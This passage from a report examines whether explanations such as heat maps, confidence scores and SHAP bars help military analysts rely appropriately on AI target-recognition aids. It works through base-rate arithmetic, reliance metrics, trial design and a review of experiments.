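A vendor could truthfully call the system 98 percent accurate, because it classifies 9,797 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly. But a program that labelled every vehicle civilian would be 99 percent accurate and miss every military vehicle.

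Confidence scores have the same problem, even when a developer has calibrated them. Suppose that half of the vehicles in the calibration images were military, and that 90 percent of the vehicles with a score of 0.9 really were military. The odds were then 9 to 1. In an area with one military vehicle for every 99 civilian ones, the odds become

$$\frac{9}{1}\times\frac{1/99}{1/1}=\frac{1}{11}$$

which is a chance of about 8 percent, although the screen still shows 0.9. This calculation assumes that each kind of vehicle looks the same to the sensor as it did in the calibration images, and that only the proportions have changed. New terrain or viewing angles can make the score less reliable still.

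Nobody is likely to know the exact share of military vehicles in an area. But if analysts record which alerts prove correct, software can show the recent share of correct alerts beside the score. The approving officer could then read "0.9; 3 of the last 10 alerts like this were correct", which is harder to misread than 0.9 alone.

A heat map that looks equally convincing on true and false alerts does not change the 32 percent chance that an alert is correct. A second sensor can raise that chance considerably. If an infrared system has the same detection and false-alarm rates and its errors are independent of the first system's, it will confirm about 90 of the 95 true alerts and only four of the 198 false ones. About 96 percent of the remaining alerts will then be correct, but the operator will miss five more military vehicles. Real sensors will probably do worse, because their errors are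 not fully independent. For example, a harvester that has just finished work may look like a launcher on radar and also have a hot engine that misleads the infrared system.

### The whaling ship

The white paper by Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB also contains the most detailed published example of an officer using a heat map. In the example, a camera on a submarine's mast scans the sea, and software draws boxes around three vessels. The software labels two as civilian but cannot classify the third. A warning shows the scores for both possible labels and the danger of choosing wrongly, which is harm to the submarine or to civilians.

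The officer clicks to analyse the vessel and gets two heat maps, produced for the white paper with RISE, the masking method. On the military heat map, the brightest area is at the front of the boat. She zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon and concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat. It is still heading towards the submarine, so she orders a dive to avoid a collision.

This is a designed scenario, not a trial. No officers used the screens, and nobody compared decisions with and without the heat maps. The white paper reports a classifier's results for a photograph of a whaling ship, but it describes the photograph as "specifically chosen". The classifier gave 28 percent to "training ship", which the white paper treats as a rather civilian class, and 20 percent to "patrol boat", a military one.

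These two scores leave 52 percent for the other 18 classes. All 20 classes came from the Jane's Fighting Ships database, so much of that 52 percent may have gone to other military types. The total for "military" could well have been higher than for "civilian", and an officer who has to choose between the two needs those totals. Even "training ship" is doubtful as a civilian class, since navies own many training ships.

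The correct answer also seems to have been missing from the list. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB acknowledge that whaling ships were apparently unknown to the system. They consider its low scores a successful indication of uncertainty, and in this case they were. But a network can also give a high score to something it has never seen. If it had returned "patrol boat, 0.9", the scores would not have been close, and the officer might have received no warning.

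A system that retrieves similar pictures from a library might cope better than a classifier with unusual ships such as whalers, because its owners could add pictures of them. *Towards Explainable Visual Vessel Recognition Using Fine-Grained Classification and Image Retrieval* compares the two approaches, partly on 15,858 images of 137 classes of military vessel. Retrieval was more flexible but slightly less accurate.

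In the scenario, the heat map showed the officer where to look, and she identified the boat from the zoomed image. This limits the harm a wrong heat map can do. Fraunhofer FHR's *Keeping an Eye on artificial Intelligence* mentions a project in which ship classifiers analysed the water instead of the ships. Suppose the network in the scenario had also relied on the waves, but the heat map had still marked the bow. The officer would still have found the harpoon and identified the boat correctly, and her only mistake would have been about why the software was unsure.

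A misleading heat map is more dangerous when the vessel is armed. A patrol boat might have a crane at the bow and a covered gun at the stern. If the network responds to the gun but the heat map marks the crane, the officer may zoom in, see a harmless crane, and conclude that it caused the military score. She would then have a reason to dismiss a correct warning. She would be safer if she inspected the whole vessel before opening the heat map, or if the display enlarged the whole vessel instead of just the marked part.

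In this scenario, diving would arguably have been sensible for either kind of vessel, so the officer's choice of label mattered much less than it would for someone deciding whether to fire.

### Movement tracks around a camp

In another scenario from Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB, an aircraft films the area around a military camp using wide-area motion imagery. Software finds vehicles and people by their movement, estimates their class from their size, and joins their positions into tracks.

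Two alerts appear at once, for a fast vehicle in the south and a group of people in the east. Bars computed with SHAP show how much the number of objects, their speed and their direction contributed to the threat assessment. For the group, the system's confidence is high that they are people but low about what they are doing. "Playing" and "running" have similar scores, and "digging" is a little lower. The system recommends getting more information, so the officer turns on two steerable cameras. They show that the people are children playing and that the vehicle, which has meanwhile turned towards the camp, is a truck carrying armed people.

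The bars may accurately show why the software raised each alert, but attackers running towards the camp could have produced the same bars as the children, because speed and direction do not reveal intent. The cameras supplied the missing evidence, though even camera images might leave doubt, since armed people on a truck could be local police.

Still, the officer can see from the bars what the assessment leaves out. If the alert for the truck rests only on speed and direction, she can add a fact that the software lacks, such as a radio message about an expected delivery. The white paper allows for this, since the officer can act before the system makes a recommendation or wait after it has made one.

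If two lorries pass under a bridge together, the tracking software may join the first half of one lorry's route to the second half of the other's. SHAP would then give a faithful explanation of a threat score for a journey that no vehicle made. A display should therefore mark the gaps in a track, so that the officer can see where the software inferred the route.

### Layers of explanation and their cost in time

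No operator can read all of this for every alert, so designers usually divide it into layers. A common scheme comes from Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report. It builds on Endsley's model of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is there, understands it, and projects what will happen next. According to *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), the display should support each step:

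- Level 1: the system's current state, goals and intended actions.
- Level 2: its reasoning and the constraints it takes into account.
- Level 3: the outcomes it expects, the chance of failure and the uncertainty of its predictions.

The Army researchers were thinking of robots and other software agents. A classifier has no goals or plans, so a version in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018) fits it better. Level 1 in that version is the input as the system perceives it. For the vehicle by the barn, Level 1 would be the detected object and the time of the radar pass. Level 2 would be the reasons for choosing "launcher" over "harvester", and Level 3 would include how often such labels are wrong. The submarine display covers all three levels with boxes and scores, heat maps, and a simulation of what happens next under each label.

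These levels describe only the system, so the analyst still has to check other sources for evidence that the classifier never received, such as a radio intercept.

*Interaction Design for Explainable AI* distinguishes two ways to present the levels. In sequential transparency, every user gets the same information in the same order for every decision. In demand-driven transparency, the user asks for what she wants. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (2021) takes the second approach, with layers for "what", "why" and "what if" that the user opens as needed. Similarly, Hughes and colleagues recommend that written intelligence include a plain assessment for everyone and a technical annex on request.

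The best way to present explanations may change as operators gain experience. DAIS's *Real-Time Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of research by Cardiff University, IBM and the US Army Research Laboratory, suggests showing live explanations on sensor feeds, at least while an operator is getting used to a new system. The technique was still in early development.

The main argument for explanations on demand is that they save time. If an analyst spent 30 seconds on the explanation for each of the 293 alerts in the earlier example, she would need almost two and a half hours. She may also have little attention to spare. In *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Situation Awareness for AEW&C Operators*, Bung Tidblom and Jansson (2021) worked with the manufacturer Saab to study airborne radar operators, who already handle several tasks and sources of information at once. Hughes and colleagues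 point out that manually corroborating an AI's output can use up the time the AI saved. They also heard a concern that detailed information about a tool might lead decision-makers to give it too much weight.

However, explanations on demand share a weakness with Al-Omari and colleagues' display, because operators may never ask about a wrong label that has a high score. It would help if every alert showed the sensor, the age of the data, the runner-up class and a warning about untested conditions. The software could show heat maps and reference images only when she asks for them. It could also open the full explanation for one alert in 20, chosen at random, so that some high-scoring labels get a second look. For 293 alerts, that would take her seven or eight minutes.

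## How is appropriate reliance measured?

Suppose an armed force is deciding which of two versions of the launcher display to issue, one that shows only the label and one that adds an explanation. To measure whether analysts rely on each version appropriately, researchers have to observe what analysts do when the label is correct and when it is wrong. Asking analysts how much they trust each version is easier, but their ratings don't show whether their reliance is appropriate.

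### What trust questionnaires measure

The most widely used trust questionnaire came from military research. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, presents a scale on which people rate statements about a system, such as whether it is reliable. The expert review in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) criticises the scale's development because Jian and colleagues tested single words, but the scale consists of statements, and it is unclear whether they tested those.

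The scale also seems to measure both trust and distrust. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) had 1,485 people rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems, and found that trust and distrust behaved as separate attitudes rather than opposite ends of one. An analyst can think that the software is usually right and still be wary of it, which is probably healthy. A single total could give her the same score as someone with no opinion.

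The nine-item Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) is a newer scale from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation. In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing describe its two parts, which cover how well people think they understand a system and how well they think it performs.

These scores can help identify whether a unit is likely to leave a new system switched off, and they predict behaviour to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice. People who used the underlying evidence more gave lower ratings, so a fall in the score may be a good sign.

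How often people follow advice does not show whether they follow the right advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, found that people with more trust accepted more correct advice and also more wrong advice. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested two methods of explaining alerts about cyberattacks on drones. Average trust ratings were almost identical, at 4.20 and 4.23, but people whose first judgment was correct kept it despite a wrong alert 29 percent of the time with one method and 11 percent with the other.

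### Agreement and switching

In most trials of reliance, the analyst first answers alone, then sees the system's answer and gives a final one. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and 20 of them used this two-step design.

Suppose a system labels 200 vehicles as launchers, and an analyst judges each vehicle before and after seeing its label. For 150 vehicles, she says "launcher" both times. She first says "harvester" for the other 50, of which 40 are launchers and 10 are harvesters. After seeing the labels, she switches to "launcher" for 30 of the 40 launchers and 6 of the 10 harvesters.

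The *agreement fraction* is the share of all final answers that match the system's, here 186 of 200, or 93 percent. This overstates her reliance, because in 150 of those cases she would have said "launcher" anyway. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which she switched to the system's answer, here 36 of 50, or 72 percent. It does not distinguish the 30 launchers she got right by switching from the six harvesters she wrongly accepted as launchers.

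When the answer is a number, researchers can use the *weight of advice*. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this as how far people shift towards the advice. If an analyst estimates that a vehicle is 10 metres long, the system estimates 14, and she then changes her estimate to 12, the weight is 0.5. This measure also doesn't show whether she was right to change her estimate.

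### The two reliance ratios

Schemmer and colleagues split the disagreements according to who was right:

$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{switches to correct advice}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong and the advice right}}=\frac{30}{40}=0.75$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{refusals of wrong advice}}{\text{cases where the person was right and the advice wrong}}=\frac{4}{10}=0.40$$

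A perfect user would score 1 on both ratios. Someone who accepted every label would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who ignored the system would score the reverse.

Now suppose the force adds an explanation. In the same 50 disagreements, the analyst switches for 34 of the launchers but keeps the original answer for only 2 of the harvesters.

| | Label only | Label and explanation |
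|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Correct decisions, out of 50 | 34 | 36 |
| Launchers wrongly rejected | 10 | 6 |
| Harvesters wrongly accepted | 6 | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 72% | 84% |

A vendor could truthfully report that the explanation increased both agreement and accuracy without mentioning that the analyst now sends two more harvesters forward as targets. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar effect with real explanations. Those that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance.

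The ratios leave out cases where the person and the system initially agreed, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the system. This is reasonable, but it excludes shared mistakes. If the analyst and the system both call a harvester a launcher, and the explanation then makes her notice the cutting bar, neither ratio changes. Shared mistakes are especially dangerous in targeting because no disagreement prompts a second look, so a trial should separately count how many of them people correct.

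### Sensitivity and response criterion

The explanation in the example could have helped the analyst tell good labels from bad ones, or it could just have made her more willing to accept any label. Signal detection theory, a way of analysing decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates these two effects. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI outputs for errors.

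In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the *hit rate* $H$ is the chance that a person who disagrees at first accepts correct advice, and the *false-alarm rate* $F$ is the chance that she accepts wrong advice. $H$ is therefore the same as relative AI reliance, and $F$ is one minus relative self-reliance. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses these formulas:

$$d'=Z(H)-Z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H)+Z(F)]$$

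The function $Z$ converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The *sensitivity* $d'$ measures how well the person distinguishes correct advice from wrong advice, and is zero if she can't. The *response criterion* $c$ measures how much evidence she demands before accepting advice. A negative value means she leans towards accepting.

Percentages of correct answers can hide this difference. An article in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, compares two people who try to recognise faces they have seen before. One correctly recognises 84 percent of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16 percent of the new ones. The other has rates of 98 and 50 percent. Both have a $d'$ of about 2, but the second person's overall accuracy is 74 percent rather than 84 because they are more willing to say "yes".

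In the launcher example, $d'$ falls from 0.42 to 0.19 when the analyst gets the explanation, and $c$ moves from −0.46 to −0.94. She therefore gained two correct decisions by accepting more labels, not by choosing better among them. With only ten harvesters, the fall in $d'$ could easily be chance, but the results show no sign of better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations also raised appropriate reliance overall without measurably helping people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and the paper warns against reading that gain as better judgement.

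Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the effects differently, by comparing the real person with an ideal decision-maker who accepts the same share of the advice but chooses the best cases to accept. If the images contain enough evidence to tell every launcher from every harvester, an ideal analyst with 36 acceptances would accept 36 launchers and reject the other 14 vehicles, for 46 correct decisions. The real analyst made 34, so she lost 12 by choosing the wrong cases and 4 by accepting too few. With the explanation she accepted 42 labels, for which the ideal is 48 correct decisions. She made 36, so she again lost 12 by choosing the wrong cases, and the whole improvement came from accepting more labels.

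### How the cost of each error changes the verdict

Counting correct decisions treats a launcher that gets away and a harvester that becomes a target as equally bad. Suppose instead that wrongly accepting a harvester is $k$ times as costly as wrongly rejecting a launcher. The total costs are

$$\text{label only: } 10+6k,\qquad \text{label and explanation: } 6+8k$$

The explanation reduces the cost only if $k$ is below 2. The table also includes two simple policies, accepting every label and ignoring the system.

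| Cost of a wrong acceptance ($k$) | Label only | Label and explanation | Accept every label | Ignore the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 14 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 22 | 22 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 28 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 5 | 40 | 46 | 50 | 40 |
| 10 | 70 | 86 | 100 | 40 |

The explanation is not the best choice at any value of $k$. When wrong acceptances matter little, the analyst would do better to accept every label. When they matter a lot, she would do better without the explanation or without the system. Researchers who compared only the two displays at $k=1$ would miss this and recommend the explanation.

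An analyst who wants to minimise the expected harm from errors should accept a label only if its chance of being correct is above $k/(k+1)$, where $k$ is how many times worse a wrong acceptance is than a wrong rejection. That threshold is 50 percent if the errors are equally bad and about 91 percent if a wrong acceptance is ten times worse. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds that people should demand less evidence from their own observation when the system has raised an alert than when it has not. Some shift towards accepting is therefore rational, and whether the analyst has shifted too far depends on $k$. A commander has to choose $k$, preferably before seeing the results, because it can't be measured in a trial.

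### What a sound trial needs

A trial of explanations needs a group that gets the recommendation without the explanation. If researchers compare explained recommendations only with unaided work, any benefit could come from the recommendation rather than the explanation. The trials by Schemmer and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues both included such a group. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* also had a group with no AI, which makes it possible to measure the effect of the recommendation itself.

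Asking for an answer before showing the advice is harder to justify as realistic, since analysts usually see the software's box on the image from the start. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this step changes the task. Someone who has already labelled an object "harvester" may stick to that answer, so the trial could underestimate how often people accept wrong labels in practice.

*Beyond AI advice* avoids this problem for some data by comparing people who saw the advice with a separate group who did not. Suppose 40 percent of unaided analysts call a certain harvester a launcher, and 70 percent do so when the system wrongly labels it a launcher. The advice could have changed the answers of the other 60 percent. It changed the answers of 30 percent of analysts, half of that group, so the false-alarm rate is 0.5. This method avoids the extra step but gives only an average for the group,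 not a result for each analyst.

The trial also needs enough wrong recommendations, so researchers usually have to plant them. These should resemble the system's real errors, such as harvesters seen from unfamiliar angles. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to spot, from random ones, which they cannot. If a trial is full of errors that people cannot detect from the screen, any explanation will look useless. Nguyen and colleagues chose cases in which the confidence score did not indicate whether the alert was correct. This forced people to look at the explanation, but it also removed a cue that a calibrated system would provide.

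Planting errors can make them more common in a study than in the field. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier was 86 percent accurate, but they picked cases so that half of its advice was wrong. People who meet that many errors may become more suspicious than they would be on duty. The mix of cases also changes whether an explanation helps. If the launcher example had 25 disagreements in which the system was right and 25 in which it was wrong, instead of 40 and 10, and the ratios stayed the same, the explanation would lower the expected number of correct decisions from 28.75 to 26.25. It raises accuracy only if the system is right in more than two-thirds of the disagreements. Researchers who plant errors should therefore report the two ratios separately and recalculate the totals for the mix they expect in the field.

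Participants should be people who do the job. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one. Nguyen and colleagues required some experience with AI, which is not the same as experience with drones. Schemmer and colleagues used the task of classifying hotel reviews as fake or genuine, which needs no training in radar and puts nobody at risk.

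The time limits in a trial should also match those of the job. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), people who monitor AI systems can miss signs of a problem that appear too briefly or that the interface presents poorly. An explanation that takes 30 seconds to read may help in an untimed trial but go unread on a busy shift.

### Why rare errors make trials large

Suppose an armed force hopes that a new explanation will reduce the share of wrong labels that analysts accept from 60 to 50 percent. A standard formula gives the number of cases needed in each group:

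$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\times(0.24+0.25)}{0.01}\approx 385$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares. The number 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement.

In each of these 385 cases, the system must be wrong and the analyst must have been right at first. If the system is wrong 5 percent of the time, and analysts are right at first in 60 percent of those cases, only 3 percent of all cases qualify. Each group would have to judge almost 13,000 images, which would take about 130 analysts judging 100 images each.

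Even this number is too small, because the formula assumes that decisions are independent. A trusting analyst tends to accept one wrong label after another, so three decisions from her provide less information than one each from three people. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of relevant cases per analyst and $\rho$ measures how similar one person's decisions are. With $m=3$ and a plausible $\rho$ of 0.1, the trial needs about 154 analysts per group.

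Planting errors in 30 percent of the images raises $m$ sixfold, to 18, and cuts the number of analysts needed to about 58 per group, which is a large reduction but less than sixfold. Having each analyst use both displays in random order would reduce the number further, but habits from one display could carry over to the other.

The studies in Raees and Papangelis's review averaged 309 participants, about as many as the trial without planted errors would need (308). Recruiting that many crowd workers is easy, but few armed forces could spare that many trained image analysts. Nguyen and colleagues had 19 people in each group, and six of the 20 alerts each person saw were wrong. Each group therefore had at most 114 chances to resist a wrong alert, and fewer once they excluded people who were wrong at first. A trial of that size can detect only very large effects.

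A small trial can also fail to detect harm from explanations. Schemmer and colleagues found that relative self-reliance among 199 participants was 2.4 percentage points lower with explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. They concluded that explanations do not influence self-reliance. But judging by the test statistic they report, the true effect could range from a fall of about ten points to a rise of about five.

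## Do explanations help operators make better decisions?

In most experiments, people who get a recommendation decide more accurately than people who work alone. Adding an explanation seldom improves their accuracy much, and it sometimes makes them more likely to accept wrong recommendations. The clearest exceptions are explanations that people can check quickly. Few of the experiments tested people who do the job, so the evidence for targeting is limited.

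### Knowing why an aid makes mistakes

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and decided whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer.

The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless they had learned why it might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when this was unwarranted.

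This is a good result when the aid is reliable, because the explanation counteracts algorithm aversion. But the same explanation can be true of a good aid and a bad one. For example, tree shadows can look like a person whether the aid mistakes one shadow in a hundred for a soldier or one in three. An operator who learns this knows why errors happen but not how often, and she will probably forgive an error more easily if she understands its cause. She needs the aid's error rate to decide how far to rely on it.

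### Knowing how often an aid is wrong

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested the effect of disclosing an automated system's reliability. They simulated a device that helps soldiers tell friend from foe by sending a signal that friendly soldiers' transponders answer. If no answer comes back, the device reports "unknown", and the target could be an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed.

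Suppose a soldier faces 50 friends and 50 enemies. If a tenth of the transponders fail, 5 of the 55 people the device labels "unknown" are friends. If half fail, 25 of 75 are. The device shows "unknown" in both cases, so the soldier cannot work out the chance that an "unknown" person is a friend without knowing how reliable the transponders are.

In the experiment, 12 of the 24 participants knew how reliable the device was. Their willingness to call a target hostile followed the device's actual reliability more closely than that of the participants who had to guess. The experiment was small, but this is one of the better results for any kind of explanation, and it required no access to a model's internals.

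A later mine-detection study found a weaker benefit. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021), Knocton, Hunter and colleagues asked 70 people from a Canadian university community, with an average age of 20, to find mines in sonar images of the seabed. The researchers inserted artificial mines with realistic noise and shadows into half of the images. In some blocks of trials, an ATR system drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine.

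The researchers varied the kind of error the system made between two settings but kept its accuracy at 83 percent. Each participant used both settings, and half learned the false-alarm rate beforehand. The middle rows of the table can be calculated from the numbers of hits and false alarms.

| | Low false-alarm setting | High false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines marked, out of 50 | 39 | 45 |
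| Empty images marked, out of 50 | 6 | 12 |
| Chance that a marked image has a mine | 87% | 79% |
| Chance that an unmarked image is empty | 80% | 88% |
| Participants' accuracy | 81% | 82% |

Participants who did not know the rate reported more mines when the system raised more false alarms. Those who did know it kept roughly the same threshold for reporting a mine in both settings, which makes sense because the share of images with mines had not changed. They also trusted the system more, but their trust was no higher at the low false-alarm setting than at the high one, and they were no better at telling mines from other objects.

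The aid itself did not help much either. Participants were right 84 percent of the time in their second block without it, slightly more often than with the aid at either setting. Practice complicates this comparison, because they had scored only 70 percent in their first unaided block and were still learning the task. Still, participants using the aid were no more accurate than the system alone, which could score 83 percent.

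Experienced analysts also respond to what they know or sense about an aid's reliability. In *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) tested 12 expert analysts of synthetic aperture radar images. When the system's markings were more reliable, the analysts found more targets but also raised more false alarms. Following a better system more often is reasonable, but it leads to mistakes when the system is wrong. The experiment varied the reliability of the markings and did not test explanations.

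In an experiment by Spain (2009), 115 people searched simulated radar images for hidden enemy targets with advice from an "expert" or "novice" aid, whose stated confidence was 25, 50 or 75 percent. Both the aid's expertise and its confidence influenced how much people trusted it and how often they followed its advice. If displayed confidence changes behaviour this way, it needs to be calibrated for the conditions in which people will see it.

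### Reference images and a second suggestion

An aid can also give the operator more evidence to compare. Zelnio and Fendley tested five levels of aid on 30 participants using camera, infrared and radar images, which makes their experiment unusually relevant to target recognition. Participants were right 63.7 percent of the time without help, 80.7 percent with one suggestion plus reference images, and 86.5 percent with two ranked suggestions. Yet they trusted the aid most when it came with reference images.

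The suggestion alone may have produced most of the 17-percentage-point increase from unaided work to one suggestion with reference images, so the increase does not measure the value of the images. The more interesting difference is between the two aids, with 193 errors per 1,000 images for one suggestion with reference images and 135 for two ranked suggestions.

Showing an analyst the classifier's second choice as well as its first can help. Suppose the first choice is right for 80 images in 100 and the second for another 12. An analyst who always accepts the first choice gets 80 right, while one who can tell which of the two fits better could get up to 92. The second choice also gives the analyst something to compare the first with. If she sees "launcher or harvester", she has a reason to look for a harvester's cutting bar, whereas a picture of a launcher may only seem to confirm the first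 label.

That explanation is plausible but not established. Zelnio and Fendley draw no firm conclusion from the difference between the aids, and with 30 participants they are right to be careful. It is more certain that an armed force would have picked a less accurate display if it had chosen between these by asking people which they trusted.

### A reason and a time stamp

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested how much of its reasoning a software agent should reveal. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of a crewed vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone. When a possible hazard appeared on the map, an agent called RoboLeader recommended a detour, which the participant could accept or reject. Messages from a commander revealed whether the hazard was real or had cleared. RoboLeader's recommendations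 were right 66 percent of the time. Participants also watched the vehicles' cameras for threats and answered questions about the situation.

One group received only the recommendation, a second also received the reason for it, and a third received both, plus the time at which RoboLeader had obtained the information. The researchers expected the reason to help, but thought adding the time would give operators too much information.

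The 60 people who completed the first experiment knew about hazards only on their current route. Giving them a reason reduced complacent behaviour, which the researchers measured mainly by how often people accepted a wrong recommendation. Adding the time undid some of this benefit, worsened performance, and made people's trust match the agent's real reliability less well.

This is awkward for designers of targeting displays, because an analyst needs to know how old a sighting is. Wright and colleagues attribute the harm to ambiguity. Someone who learns that a report is several hours old still has to decide whether the hazard has gone, and may find it easier to accept the agent's recommendation. If they are right, showing what the delay means for the decision might help, though the experiment did not test this. For the launcher by the barn, the display could show "may have moved up to 27 kilometres"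 instead of "40 minutes old".

In the second experiment, participants also received information about hazards on the proposed detour. Giving them the agent's reason now had little effect on complacency, while giving them the time again seemed to lead to quicker decisions and worse performance. Differences between individuals mattered more than in the first experiment. The agent's reason may therefore be most useful to people who lack other evidence, since it adds little once they can compare the routes themselves.

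### Showing uncertainty to soldiers

*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) reports an experiment that tested 36 active-duty US soldiers and analysed data from 29. In virtual reality, another soldier walked towards the participant from 50 or 75 metres away. The participant had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether the soldier was a friend or an enemy, while watching nearby windows for a civilian. Some soldiers wore a purely friendly or enemy pattern, and others wore a mixture of the two.

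In one condition, the display showed only a box around the approaching soldier. In the other two, it added a threat estimate that changed ten times a second, either as a horizontal bar or as a row of ten dots. The dots show the probability as a count, such as eight out of ten. The researchers programmed the estimate to become more accurate and less uncertain as the soldier came closer.

The researchers expected the estimates to improve decisions and the dots to work best, but found little evidence that either display reduced errors overall. The displays did change which errors people made. The table shows the estimated share of wrong answers when the camouflage pattern was pure.

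| Display | "Enemy", starting at 50 m | "Friendly", starting at 50 m | "Enemy", starting at 75 m | "Friendly", starting at 75 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box only | 10% | 34% | 18% | 38% |
| Box and bar | 10% | 27% | 39% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 5% | 28% | 33% | 37% |

When soldiers saw only a box, they were cautious about answering "enemy", so those answers were wrong less often than "friendly" answers. Gardony and colleagues think this reflects military training to avoid shooting friends. When soldiers saw a threat estimate, the caution disappeared for those who started farther away. The share of "enemy" answers that misidentified friends rose from 18 percent to 33 or 39 percent.

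These estimates are rough. The range of likely values for the dots, 20 to 47 percent, overlaps with the range for the box alone, 6 to 34 percent. The range printed for the bar does not contain the bar's estimate, presumably because of a misprint. But the direction of the change is worrying, because people relied on the display more at the greater distance, where it was less accurate.

Gardony and colleagues interpret the change as greater trust in the display. They inferred this from the soldiers' answers and did not ask about trust. The soldiers may instead have found the pattern hard to see and used whatever other information they had. Either way, showing the estimate's uncertainty did not prevent the loss of caution. Participants answered after 3.3 seconds on average, so they had little time to think about what a changing row of dots meant.

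### Heat maps on top of a detector's answer

*RISE*-style heat maps and similar overlays can be redundant for detectors, which already draw a box around each object they find. *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?* tested whether a heat map adds anything to the detector's output. Seeing the output improved people's understanding of which features the detector used and of some individual results, especially false alarms, but adding a saliency map brought no further benefit.

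The heat maps may not have improved understanding because people could already work out the detector's behaviour without them. Maps of where people looked suggested that they already paid attention to the features that mattered to the detector. Earlier research on image classifiers, however, found that saliency maps improved understanding.

Neither the output nor the heat maps helped people distinguish the detector's hits from its misses or understand the system as a whole, both of which an armed force would like operators to be able to do. The experiment is indirect evidence about targeting because it measured how well people understood the AI, not the quality of the decisions they based on it. People may also be less likely to look at the right features in a radar image than in a photograph.

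Wazzan studied the decisions people made when matching images with the help of an AI. Visual explanations changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. People who knew more about AI did better, although they used the explanations less. They went through the highest-ranked images systematically and used the explanation to verify a match, while people who knew less tended to search exhaustively. This suggests that a good search routine mattered more than the explanation.

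### A dashboard or a conversation

In their experiment on drone intrusion alerts, Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of presenting the same system. One group of 19 people saw only the system's verdict on each alert. A second group had a dashboard with SHAP values, counterfactuals and a tool for changing inputs to see the effect on the verdict. The third group could ask about the same information in ordinary language, and a language model ran the explanation tools and summarised the results.

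| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final answers that were correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation raised accuracy compared with showing the verdict alone. But the system was right on 14 of the 20 alerts, so anyone who accepted all of its verdicts would have scored 70 percent. The explanations raised people's accuracy to about that level, largely by making them agree with the system more often.

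The third row shows how often people gave up a correct first answer for wrong advice. This happened 43 percent of the time in the verdict-only group, 71 percent with the dashboard, and 89 percent with the conversation. In all three groups, people were more likely to switch to wrong advice than to correct advice. This may be partly because Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included cases in which the system was confident and wrong, and each person had only a few disagreements with the system.

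For four of the five measures, the reported test statistics look too large for 57 people. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives about 10 for the third row of the table instead of the reported 38, though 10 still suggests a real difference between the three groups. For the second row, it gives between 1 and 2 instead of 11, so the differences in that row could easily be chance. The gap between the dashboard and the conversation in the third row could be chance too, so the experiment is better evidence that explanations made people give in than that conversation is worse than a dashboard.

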